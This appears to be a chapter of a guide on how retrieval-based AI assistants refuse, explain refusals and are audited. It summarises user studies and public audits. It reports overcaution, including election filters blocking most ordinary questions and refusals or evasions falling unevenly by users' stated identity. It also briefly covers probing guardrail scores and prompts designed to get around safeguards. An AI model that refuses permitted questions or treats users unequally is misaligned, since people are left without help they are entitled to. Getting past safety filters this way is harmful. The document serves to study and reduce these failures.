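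Most assistants that only explain a handbook or a returns policy are unlikely to count as high-risk. The category includes systems that help decide who gets a university place, a loan or a public benefit, and some AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems have been delayed until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. To prepare, a provider could switch off each check in turn, record what users receive, and keep the results with the system's technical documentation.

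## Tell the user why there is no answer

A user who gets no answer has to decide whether to reword the question, look elsewhere or give up. The best choice depends on whether the request was harmful, out of scope or unanswerable from the documents. In each case, the assistant should say what it didn't answer, give the reason in general terms and suggest a next step.

| Reason | Sample message |
|---|---|
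| Harmful request | I can't help with giving someone medicine without their knowledge, because it could seriously injure them. If somebody may have taken too much, call the emergency number now. |
| Out of scope | I can't recommend courses for next term, because advisers do that. I can list the courses that count towards your degree, or you can book an adviser here. |
| No support in the documents | I couldn't find the deadline for dropping a course in this year's handbook. The registrar's office can confirm it. The closest section I found is "Late drops". |

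The third message says only that the search found no answer. It doesn't say "There is no deadline" because that would be a claim about the university's rules, and a student might act on it. If a check has broken down, the message should instead mention a temporary fault so that the user knows to try again later.

The program should choose the message based on which check stopped the request. A model that explains its own refusal may give the wrong reason, just as the models in *RefusalBench* tended to label other flaws as missing information. A student who gets the wrong reason may keep rewording a question that the assistant will never answer.

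### How much to explain

Explaining a block can help honest users reword a request. If the message reveals that the word "kill" caused the block, a user who wants to end a computer process can write "stop" instead. But an attacker can use the same hint. Showing the guardrail's score would help an attacker even more, because they could change a few words at a time and keep each change that lowered the score. Even a flat refusal reveals that an attempt failed, so withholding the details slows this kind of probing but can't prevent it.

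This argument for secrecy applies mainly to harmful requests. Telling users that advisers handle course choices, or that the handbook lacks a date, doesn't help them do harm, so those messages can be specific. An exception is a document that the user isn't allowed to see. "I can't show you the redundancy plan" confirms that a plan exists, so a safer reply is "I couldn't find an answer in the documents available to you."

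When a request is blocked as harmful, a reasonable compromise is to tell the user the broad category, leave out the matched words and the score, and let them ask a person to review the block. The message shouldn't accuse the user, because most blocked users may be innocent when harmful requests are rare.

### How people rate different refusals

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people in the United States to imagine having a harmless or malicious reason for a question, then rate a chatbot's reply. Each person rated eight pre-written replies on scales from 1 to 7. The chatbot did not retrieve any documents. The table shows the average ratings.

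| Reply | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration | Willingness to use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.35 | 2.30 | 5.49 |
| Partial answer | 4.11 | 4.41 | 3.41 | 4.28 |
| Refusal with an explanation | 2.84 | 4.25 | 4.61 | 3.30 |
| Refusal with a related suggestion | 2.78 | 3.58 | 4.57 | 3.24 |
| Flat refusal | 2.07 | 2.72 | 5.15 | 2.51 |

An explanation raised satisfaction by about 0.8 points over a flat refusal, while a partial answer raised it by about 2 points. The partial answers in this study were deliberately vague and didn't disclose that anything was missing, yet people rated them at least as transparent as refusals that gave a reason. A RAG assistant shouldn't copy this style, because a user who doesn't know that part of the answer is missing can't look for it. The study didn't test partial answers that state what is missing.

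The imagined motive made little difference to people's ratings overall. They generally preferred a full answer even when playing someone malicious, so ratings like these can help with wording a refusal but not with deciding what to refuse.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared refusals with wrong answers in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. They showed 599 people replies to 18 general questions on subjects such as health and law. One group saw no refusals, while the others saw two or four, with or without a reason. The reasons were that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or had found conflicting information. Half of the replies that weren't refusals were wrong. A RAG assistant might well give those reasons, but these replies were also pre-written and involved no search.

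On a five-point scale, people rated their satisfaction with correct answers about 0.75 points higher than with wrong ones. They rated answers of both kinds about 1.9 points higher than refusals. They recognised that the wrong answers were less accurate on average, but still found them more satisfying than no answer. A builder who loosens the faithfulness gate until users complain less could therefore give them more wrong answers. The participants had nothing to lose from a wrong answer, unlike a student who misses a deadline because of one.

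When two of the 18 replies people saw were refusals (11%), giving a reason raised satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91. When four were refusals (22%), satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance. The gate in the earlier example withheld about 15% of 10,000 drafts, between those two rates, so it isn't clear how much an explanation would help its users.

Refusing some questions didn't make people trust the other answers more, and it didn't detectably lower their overall rating of the system. But people who strongly dislike uncertainty rated the systems that refused 0.41 points lower. They were also worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, so giving them more answers to please them would be especially risky.

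Neither experiment measured whether explanations helped honest users correct their requests or helped attackers get past a filter, so the dispute over how much detail to give is based more on argument than on these results.

### Answering with a warning

An assistant can also give a doubtful answer and admit the doubt. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Examining the Impact of Large Language Models' Uncertainty Expression on User Reliance*, using answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, a retrieval-augmented system. They saved the answers in advance, including links to sources, and changed only the opening words. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Copilot's answers were right for four of the eight.

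When half of the answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but it seems like", people agreed with the system 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% without warnings. Their own accuracy rose from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal warnings, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like", had smaller effects that could be due to chance. The first-person warnings also lowered people's willingness to rely on the system in future from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5.

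The researchers placed the warnings at random, so a warning didn't indicate that an answer was more likely to be wrong. The warnings probably helped by making people check. In the group with first-person warnings, people reported doing their own web search for 34.1% of the answers with a warning and 23.0% of those without one. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that how often people checked answers also depended on how finely the system broke down its uncertainty.

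Checking was especially worthwhile in the Copilot experiment because half the answers were wrong. If an assistant's selective risk is 2.4%, random warnings will mostly make users doubt correct answers. The builder should instead have the program add warnings only to answers with low support scores. The model is a poor judge of when to warn, since *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that language models systematically fail to represent their own uncertainty. A warning is too weak a safeguard for a medicine dose, so the assistant should withhold the doubtful answer.

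### What to offer instead of an answer

A refusal can end the exchange or give the user another way to get help.

| Reply | When it works best | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | The request is clearly malicious | An innocent user has nowhere to go |
| Partial answer | The supported part is useful and safe by itself | The user may take it for the whole answer |
| Source passages | The search worked but the draft failed | The user may misread them, or they may be harmful |
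| Suggested rephrasing | The question is close to a permitted one | The new question may fail too |
| Handover to a person | The question needs judgement or is urgent | The user may have to wait |

Some evidence supports showing source passages. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that showing sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers. However, participants saw the sources alongside an answer, and people may use sources differently when there is no answer to check.

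An assistant that withholds an answer should display the relevant passage, with the document's title and date, because links alone may not be enough. In the Copilot experiment, people clicked a link for about a third of the questions but claimed to have used the linked sources for about two-thirds. One participant assumed an answer was right if the title of a link agreed with it.

The Carolina Guide suggests rephrasings for some out-of-scope questions. When its first agent rejects a question, it picks out the policy-related keywords and searches the permitted documents for them. If it finds a match, it writes one or more questions that the system is allowed to answer, and the student can click one to submit it. For example, "Which courses should I take next term?" might become "Which courses meet the science requirement?" This adds about 150 milliseconds, which few students would notice.

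Torkian and Zhou haven't yet tested these suggestions with users. They propose measuring how often students click them, how satisfied the students are, and how often the suggestions are wrong. A keyword match doesn't mean the documents can answer the new question, so a student could click a suggestion and get a second refusal. The builder could prevent most of these second refusals by running a search and a sufficiency check on each suggested question before showing it. At the speeds reported for the Carolina Guide's search and for RINSE, this would take less than a quarter of a second. An assistant shouldn't suggest rephrasings for requests it blocks as harmful, since that could give attackers wording that gets through.

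A person can resolve questions that no document covers, but may not be available soon. At the University of South Carolina, students wait two to seven days for an adviser's office hours. The assistant should tell the user how long the wait is likely to be. It should also forward the question and the passages it found, so that the user doesn't have to start again. Neither of the two refusal experiments tested handing the question to a person, so they don't show whether people prefer that to a partial answer or a rephrasing.

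### Who gets refused more often

Some users may get more false refusals than others. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two small open models to complete about 2,200 unfinished sentences on gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts, the user introduced himself as a Black, White or Singaporean man working as a sales executive. In others, the user gave no introduction and wrote the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English. The models had no documents to search.

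Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused. The other model, Gemma-3-12B, refused 7.5 percentage points more often when the user said he was Black, and 1.8 points less often when he said he was Singaporean, than when he said he was White.

Haq and Saldías counted 1,743 of these replies, but only 38 openly declined. The rest were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt. Evasions still waste the user's time, and they were very unevenly distributed. Gemma evaded 630 of the requests from the user who said he was Black.

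In Haq and Saldías's counts, African American English led to 116 evasions, slightly more than the 95 for standard English with no introduction. The three versions with an introduction averaged about 490, so leaving out the introduction seems to have mattered much more than writing in African American English. Haq and Saldías describe dialect as a way past the model's safeguards, which better fits Singaporean English, with only 16 evasions.

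*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that false refusals depend most on the choice of model, then on the task, the user's described identity and the wording of the prompt. Newer model families generally made fewer false refusals, but newer versions of Gemma made more. The contrast between Gemma and Qwen fits this finding, so a builder can't assume one model's results apply to another.

Language and education may also matter. Haq and Saldías summarise an earlier study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, which added short user biographies to test questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B, all now old models, withheld information more often from users with weaker English, less education or origins outside the United States.

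A builder can reduce the effect of stated identity by not sending profile details to the model unless the question requires them. The Carolina Guide already keeps personal data from outside models to protect privacy. Withholding profile details doesn't help when users mention their identity themselves, and it doesn't remove differences in dialect or fluency.

A RAG assistant could also add inequalities of its own, because a question in dialect or second-language English may resemble the official documents less closely and so fall below a similarity cut-off. The experiments on identity and dialect didn't test this.

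People with limited English, who are the most likely to have this problem, were also largely missing from the experiments on refusal messages. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, 96.5% of participants were native speakers. Of the 480 people in Zheng and colleagues' study, one reported intermediate English and none reported beginner English. Short sentences and a telephone number may help people with limited English more than a detailed explanation would, but we can't confirm that from these studies.

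### Where people go after a refusal

A refusal prevents harm only if the user doesn't get a worse answer elsewhere. Suppose half the users an assistant refuses go on to ask a general chatbot that is wrong one time in five. One refusal in ten would then lead to a wrong answer, and the assistant's selective risk wouldn't include those errors.

In the Copilot experiment, though, people did better with no AI answers than with answers that were wrong half the time. A separate group of 114 people who received no AI answers reported doing their own web search for 92.9% of the questions. They got 74.2% right, compared with 63.9% for people who saw Copilot's answers without warnings, and took less time.

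This group never experienced a refusal, though, and they were paid to answer questions that a web search could help with. A student who needs an unpublished department rule may find nothing online and ask a friend who remembers last year's version. Nahar and colleagues leave what people do after a refusal to future research, and Zheng and colleagues measured only how willing people were to use the chatbot again, so neither study shows how often a refusal leads people to a less careful source. Until builders know this about their own users, the safest refusal includes a link or telephone number for a source the organisation trusts.

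## Audit the balance between refusing and answering

An auditor sends questions to the whole assistant, as a user would, and counts false refusals, missed refusals and wrong answers in the same test. Testing each check separately can't show how often the assistant refuses, because a good question has to pass every check. The auditor can be the operator, testing its own system before each release, or an outsider.

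### Build sets of questions with known right outcomes

The auditor has to decide in advance which questions deserve an answer. A test of a pharmacy's assistant might contain six groups:

| Group | Example | Right outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | When do you close on Saturday? | Answer |
| Harmless but sounds harmful | How do I get rid of my late grandmother's morphine? | Answer: the pharmacy takes back unused medicines |
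| On topic but not in the documents | Will you stock the new hay fever spray? | State that the documents don't cover it |
| False premise | Why did you stop giving flu jabs? (It didn't.) | Correct the premise |
| Out of scope | Which of my two doctors is right? | Refer to a pharmacist |
| Harmful | How do I forge a prescription for morphine? | Refuse |

The answerable questions should come from real traffic, including short and badly spelt ones. To make an unanswerable question, an operator can take an answerable one and remove the supporting passage from a test copy of the collection. The remaining passages are still on topic, which can lead the model to guess. The operator then has to check that no other document contains the answer. An outsider can't remove documents, so they have to find gaps by reading the collection.

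Researchers have published sets of harmless questions that sound harmful. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 harmless prompts of ten types, such as prompts that use words with both a violent and an ordinary meaning. It also has 200 harmful prompts that resemble them, because a system that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) has 80,000 prompts, including a harder subset of about 1,000. Language models wrote the prompts by turning harmful requests into harmless ones that still sound alarming. Models also decided which prompts were harmless, so an auditor should read a sample before trusting the labels.

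Both sets are better for testing an input guardrail alone than for testing a whole RAG assistant, because they come without documents. If a university's assistant replies that its handbook has nothing about ending a computer process, the refusal is correct, but a simple tally would count it as a false refusal. The auditor also needs a local set of questions that sound alarming but that the collection can answer, like the one about the grandmother's morphine.

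The size of each group limits what the auditor can claim. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 299 independent tests would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. An auditor therefore needs 299 tests without a failure to claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. The claim covers only the kind of question tested, so 299 tests without a failure in English don't support a claim about questions in Spanish.

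### Repeat the questions in other wordings and languages

Other auditors could copy the design of *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation. ISD tested six models on questions about voting in ten US states. For each state, it asked every model 15 ordinary voter questions and five about disputed claims, all in both English and Spanish, for a total of 400 replies per model.

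An audit in one language can miss a large problem in another. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day reporting from six regional BBC services. Average accuracy was 88.9% to 91.3% for five services but only 79.3% for Hindi. The chatbots could read Hindi well, but their searches often failed to find the Hindi article, and they answered from an English source with different details.

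The wording of the question matters even more. On four days, the researchers inserted one small false detail into each question from the US and Canadian service. Four leading models had scored 88–96% on ordinary questions. With the false details, Grok 4 scored 70.0% and GPT-5 scored 19.0%. Gemini 3 Pro pointed out 80% of the false details but gave the right final answer to 55% of the questions, so an auditor has to record both rates. These scores probably overstate the chatbots' accuracy, which dropped by 16–17% when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options.

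An assistant can treat the same prompt differently from one day to the next. AI Forensics' *Searching for Moderation*, which tested ChatGPT's search feature around the 2024 US election, found that the feature applied its limits on election questions inconsistently between runs. The auditor should ask each question several times, in a new conversation each time. Repeated runs of one question aren't independent tests, so the target of 299 means 299 different questions.

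### Label the outcome and the reason

Each reply needs a label for its outcome: correct answer, partial answer, wrong or unsupported answer, refusal, evasion, or technical error. A reply that opens with an apology and then answers counts as an answer. Each refusal also needs a label for the reason the assistant gave, such as harm, scope, or lack of evidence.

The reason helps locate the fault. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant refuses the question about the grandmother's morphine. If it replies that it can't discuss controlled drugs, the guardrail probably blocked the request. If it replies that it found no information, the search probably missed the policy on unused medicines. A toolkit for news assistants from the EBU and BBC lists the refusal of legitimate questions as a fault in its own right, alongside an over-confident tone. (The EBU is the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of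 public broadcasters.)

A language model can label thousands of replies, but human reviewers have to check its labels, because automated judges disagree about what is harmful and what the sources support. The reviewers should read the replies on which two judges disagree and a random sample of the rest. Without that sample, the auditor would miss the mistakes that both judges make. The reviewers shouldn't know which system wrote each reply.

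The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) shows how much work human labelling takes. 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to a shared set of questions without knowing which assistant had written them. Staff at each broadcaster then checked every significant problem the journalists reported. This check could remove false alarms, but it was less likely to find errors the journalists missed.

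### What an outsider cannot see

An outsider sees only the reply, and "I can't help with that" might come from the input guardrail, a failed search, the sufficiency check, the faithfulness gate, the answering model or a timeout, each of which needs a different fix. They also can't read a draft that a gate withheld, so they can detect a false refusal only by asking a question whose answer they already know.

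Comparing two routes to the same model can help show where a block comes from. *(S)elected Moderation* (Romano, Stanusch et al., 2024) found that Google's Gemini blocked election questions on its website but not through its API, the connection other programs use. The block therefore came from something Google had added to the website.

AlgorithmWatch, a research group, couldn't automate its questions to the Gemini chatbot, so it used the API. Before three German state elections in 2024, 45% to 60% of the API's answers were inaccurate. The website's filter therefore seems to have been stopping many bad answers, but the API can use different settings, so the website might have made fewer or different mistakes.

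An operator can avoid this guesswork by logging the score and verdict of every check, the threshold and software version in use, the retrieved passages and any withheld draft. People can then read a random sample of the refusals from each check and count how many were false. The sample also reflects what users really ask, but it contains private questions, so the operator should restrict who reads it and delete it after the audit.

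### Compare two systems on the same questions

Suppose an auditor asks two assistants the same 1,000 answerable and 200 unanswerable questions.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable: correct answer | 910 | 768 |
| Answerable: wrong answer | 50 | 12 |
| Answerable: false refusal | 40 | 220 |
| Unanswerable: missed refusal | 60 | 10 |
| Unanswerable: correct refusal | 140 | 190 |
| Coverage | 85.0% | 65.8% |
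| Selective risk | 10.8% | 2.8% |

System A handles 87.5% of questions correctly, against 79.8% for B, but it also gives 110 bad answers (wrong answers and missed refusals), against 22 for B. An auditor's choice between them would therefore depend on whether they measured the share of questions handled correctly or counted only bad answers.

The cost rule for setting thresholds can settle the matter. With a correct answer worth 1, a false refusal costing 0.5, a bad answer costing c and a correct refusal scored as zero, the totals are:

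- System A: 910 − 0.5 × 40 − 110c = 890 − 110c
- System B: 768 − 0.5 × 220 − 22c = 658 − 22c

The totals are equal when 88c = 232, so A ranks first if the weight given to a bad answer, c, is below about 2.6. The council's assistant for bin collections would probably do better with A, and the pharmacy's with B.

The crossover also depends on the share of questions that the documents can't answer, which is one in six in this test. If traffic had only 50 unanswerable questions for every 1,000 answerable ones, A would rank first until the penalty for a bad answer reached about 4.6. If the two kinds were equally common, B would overtake A at about 0.8. An auditor should therefore report results for answerable and unanswerable questions separately, so that each operator can weight them to match its own traffic.

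An inaccurate judge can also change the ranking. Suppose an automated judge misses 30% of the bad answers and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. It would flag about 95 answers from A and 31 from B, so B's advantage would appear to be about three to one instead of the true five to one. The crossover would rise from 2.6 to about 4, so at a penalty of 3 the auditor would choose A even though B is better. If people check a sample of the judge's labels for each system, the auditor can estimate these error rates and correct the totals.

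### False claims in the news

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, audits leading chatbots on false claims that are spreading online. For each of ten claims, it writes a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious request meant to get around safeguards, according to Euronews (2025). Each chatbot gets 30 prompts, and for each one it either repeats the claim, debunks it or doesn't respond to it.

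NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares ten chatbots in August 2024 and August 2025. Non-responses fell from 31% to 0%, while responses repeating falsehoods rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard calls this a "structural tradeoff" that came with live web search, which let chatbots answer more questions but also led them to unreliable sites.

The chatbots look better on NewsGuard's broader failure rate, which also counts non-responses. According to its press release, this rate fell from 49% to 35%, so debunkings must have risen from 51% to 65%. With the weights from the two-system comparison, the 2025 chatbots did better overall if the penalty for a falsehood is below about 1.7, and worse if it is higher. But declining a malicious request may be the right response, and if non-responses carry no penalty, the threshold falls to about 0.8.

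In other months, falsehoods did not consistently rise as non-responses fell. Falsehoods fell from 28.5% in NewsGuard's June 2025 audit to 20% in NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), and non-responses also fell, from 11.5% to 5%. A month later, falsehoods had risen by 15 percentage points, while non-responses had fallen by 5. The claims change between audits, so a few unusually persuasive ones can change the total considerably. In January 2026, the rate of repeated falsehoods across 11 chatbots was more than 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

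These rates don't apply to ordinary use, since two-thirds of the prompts are leading or malicious. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends using such prompts on the grounds that some real users have an agenda. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells data for chatbot guardrails, though that doesn't make its counts wrong.

### Ordinary questions about the news

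In the EBU and BBC study, 22 broadcasters working in 14 languages put ordinary questions, such as "Who is the Pope?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The 30 shared questions came from audience searches. The study favoured topics that many of the broadcasters had covered, so nearly every refusal would have been a false refusal.

The assistants refused 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%). Journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers to the shared questions. Sourcing problems, such as a link that didn't support the claim, were the most common (31% of answers), and 20% of answers had a significant problem with accuracy. Wrong answers numbered in the hundreds in this study, far more than false refusals.

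The BBC had run a smaller version in December 2024, and its own results from the two rounds show the opposite trend from NewsGuard's. Refusals fell from 13 to one, but the share of answers with a significant problem also fell, from 51% to 37%, and accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. Gemini made 12 of the 13 refusals in the first round and none in the second, while its rate of accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%.

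Between the rounds, the BBC also switched to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, and Gemini moved to a newer model. The broadcasters had to choose the second set of questions further in advance, so it contained fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly. Easier questions may therefore explain part of the improvement.

The study also differs from normal use because the prompts asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, and broadcasters that normally block the assistants from their sites removed those blocks for the test. The broadcasters, as publishers, also have an interest in how assistants treat their work. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości* ("How artificial intelligence distorts the news") (Markowska, 2026) reports that in January 2026 a Polish research organisation presented a repeat of the study with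 similar results.

### Election questions in 2024

An older example of heavy blocking comes from the 2024 elections. In 2023, AI Forensics, a European non-profit, found factual errors in about 30% of Copilot's answers to simple election questions. After further investigations and an inquiry from the European Commission, Microsoft and Google added filters to stop their chatbots answering such questions. Romano and colleagues then measured how often the filters worked, and found that Gemini blocked 98% of election prompts and Copilot about half. ChatGPT's website had no additional filter.

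Copilot's blocking rate depended heavily on language. For questions about the European Parliament elections, it was 90% in English, 80% in Polish and 72% in French, but only 28% in German. An auditor who tested only in English would have concluded that the filter worked well.

Gemini's refusal rate depended on the questions. *Who Would Chatbots Vote For?* (2024) gave Gemini 24 prompts about the political parties in each EU country. Gemini answered 17 of the prompts about Cyprus and one of those about Poland. Across the 20 countries listed, it answered 139 of 480 prompts, so it refused about 71%, well below the 98% that Romano and colleagues found with other prompts.

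These studies measured only blocking, so they can't show how good the remaining answers were. Democracy Reporting International's *When Misinformation Becomes Disinformation* examined both refusals and answer quality for the same European elections. Copilot refused more often than in the group's earlier study and answered no questions in English or Portuguese. Of the 30 specific answers it gave in other languages, 11 were partly or completely wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 22% to 55%, so the exact rate is very uncertain, but these answers were clearly not safe to rely on.

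A filter like this blocks a topic whether or not the model's answer would have been right. It reduces coverage without making the remaining answers more reliable, as does a gate whose scores are no better than chance.

### Legal research tools and GOV.UK Chat

Legal research tools are closer to the assistants most builders make, because they answer from a controlled collection. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested several commercial tools on more than 200 legal questions, some with false premises. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and gave false answers, or answers that misused their sources, to about 17%. Ask Practical Law AI gave such answers at a similar rate, but more than 60% of its replies were incomplete, meaning that it refused or gave no proper support.

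More than two in five of Ask Practical Law AI's complete answers were therefore false, against about one in five for Lexis+ AI. Ask Practical Law AI's caution didn't make it more reliable, perhaps because it searched a smaller collection. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% of questions accurately and gave false answers to 33%. All these products have changed since the tests.

In January 2024, the Government Digital Service reported on its pilot of GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions using content from the UK government's website. Nearly 70% of the users who took part in a survey found the answers useful, but the agency concluded that the answers weren't yet accurate enough for a government site. Publishing the accuracy finding was helpful because users' opinions alone can mislead. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, people were more satisfied with wrong answers than with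 refusals. An operator that publishes survey results should also publish its rates of false refusals, missed refusals and wrong answers.

### Did fewer refusals cause more errors?

The table shows the main results. Each audit defines errors differently, so each row describes only one audit, and the table doesn't rank the audits.

| Audit | Refusals or non-responses | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2024 | 31% | 18% repeated a falsehood |
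| NewsGuard, August 2025 | 0% | 35% repeated a falsehood |
| BBC only, December 2024 | 13 | 51% of 362 answers had a significant problem |
| BBC only, May–June 2025 | 1 | 37% of 237 answers had a significant problem |
| EBU and BBC, all broadcasters, 2025 | 0.5% | 45% had a significant problem |
| Romano and colleagues, Gemini, 2024 | 98% | Not measured |
| Democracy Reporting International, Copilot, 2024 | All questions in English and Portuguese, some in other languages | 11 of 30 specific answers |
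| Magesh and colleagues, Lexis+ AI | About 18% incomplete | 17% false |
| Magesh and colleagues, Ask Practical Law AI | More than 60% incomplete | 17% false |

Only NewsGuard's yearly comparison shows fewer refusals alongside more errors, and it can't show that the drop in refusals caused the rise in errors. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that developers made chatbots more willing to answer and gave them web access during the same year. Either change could have increased the errors.

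Perplexity's results suggest that greater willingness to answer doesn't explain the whole rise. Perplexity debunked every false claim in August 2024, so it had no refusals to give up, yet a year later it repeated 46.67% of false claims, according to The Decoder. It was one of ten chatbots, so it contributed 4.7 percentage points to the average rise of 17. That share, more than a quarter, can't have come from dropping refusals and is more likely due to worse search results or harder claims.

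The EBU and BBC study cites NewsGuard to support the idea that errors increase when assistants try to answer everything. Its own comparison of the BBC's two rounds shows the opposite, although too much else changed between the rounds for this to disprove the idea. Better models can reduce both kinds of error at once, which can hide the effect of answering more questions.

An operator can directly test the effect of a check by running the same model on the same questions and documents with that check on and then off. If the assistant gives 100 more answers with the check off, and people judge 80 of them sound, the check was withholding four good answers for every bad one. The cost rule shows whether that was worthwhile. None of the public audits could run this test, because outsiders can't switch off a company's checks.

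### Scores that reward silence or guessing

An auditor who counts only errors rewards assistants for refusing to answer. Gemini's election filter would have come close to a perfect score by that measure, even though a voter who asked an ordinary question got no answer. Developers could improve their scores by blocking more topics.

Counting only answers rewards guessing, as Kalai and colleagues argue about model benchmarks. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) describes an earlier study in which ChatGPT Search was the only tool to answer all 200 questions. It would have ranked first by number of answers, but 57% of them were completely wrong.

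A single score with fixed penalties would solve this only for operators who agree with the penalties. It's better to publish the counts for every outcome and the value of c at which the ranking changes. Readers can then decide which side of that value their assistant is on.

The audit should also compare the assistant with whatever people would use if it refused. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared chatbots with search engines. A chatbot failed if it didn't challenge a false narrative at all. A search engine failed only if all the relevant links on the first page offered false information, which is a fairly lenient test. The chatbots still failed less often. For questions like these, refusing and leaving the user to search could do more harm than answering.

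### Live systems change between tests

A company may update its assistant the day after an audit, so some people doubt that audits are worth doing. NewsGuard acknowledges that repeating its tests weeks later will probably give different results, partly because chatbots start to cite newly published corrections. The EBU and BBC study lists the version of each assistant it tested, but ChatGPT's default model had changed by the time the study came out in October 2025.

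An outdated audit can't support a claim about the current error rate, but it can still reveal a kind of failure to look for, such as a filter that works in English but not in German. The auditor should record the date, product version, settings, language and location with every reply. To compare two assistants, the auditor should question both in the same week and in random order, so that an update or a major news event is less likely to affect only one of them.

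Dividing the questions into a fixed set and a new one helps with comparisons over time. The fixed set shows whether the assistant has changed, but its results become less meaningful if developers learn the questions and correct only those answers. Keeping the fixed questions private reduces this risk. The new set covers current topics, though a change in its results may only mean that the questions were harder.

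An operator has an easier task because it knows when its own system changes. It can run the whole audit before releasing a new model, prompt, threshold or document collection, and put the same questions to the old version. Any question that the old version answered correctly and the new one refuses deserves human review, even if the overall refusal rate hasn't changed.
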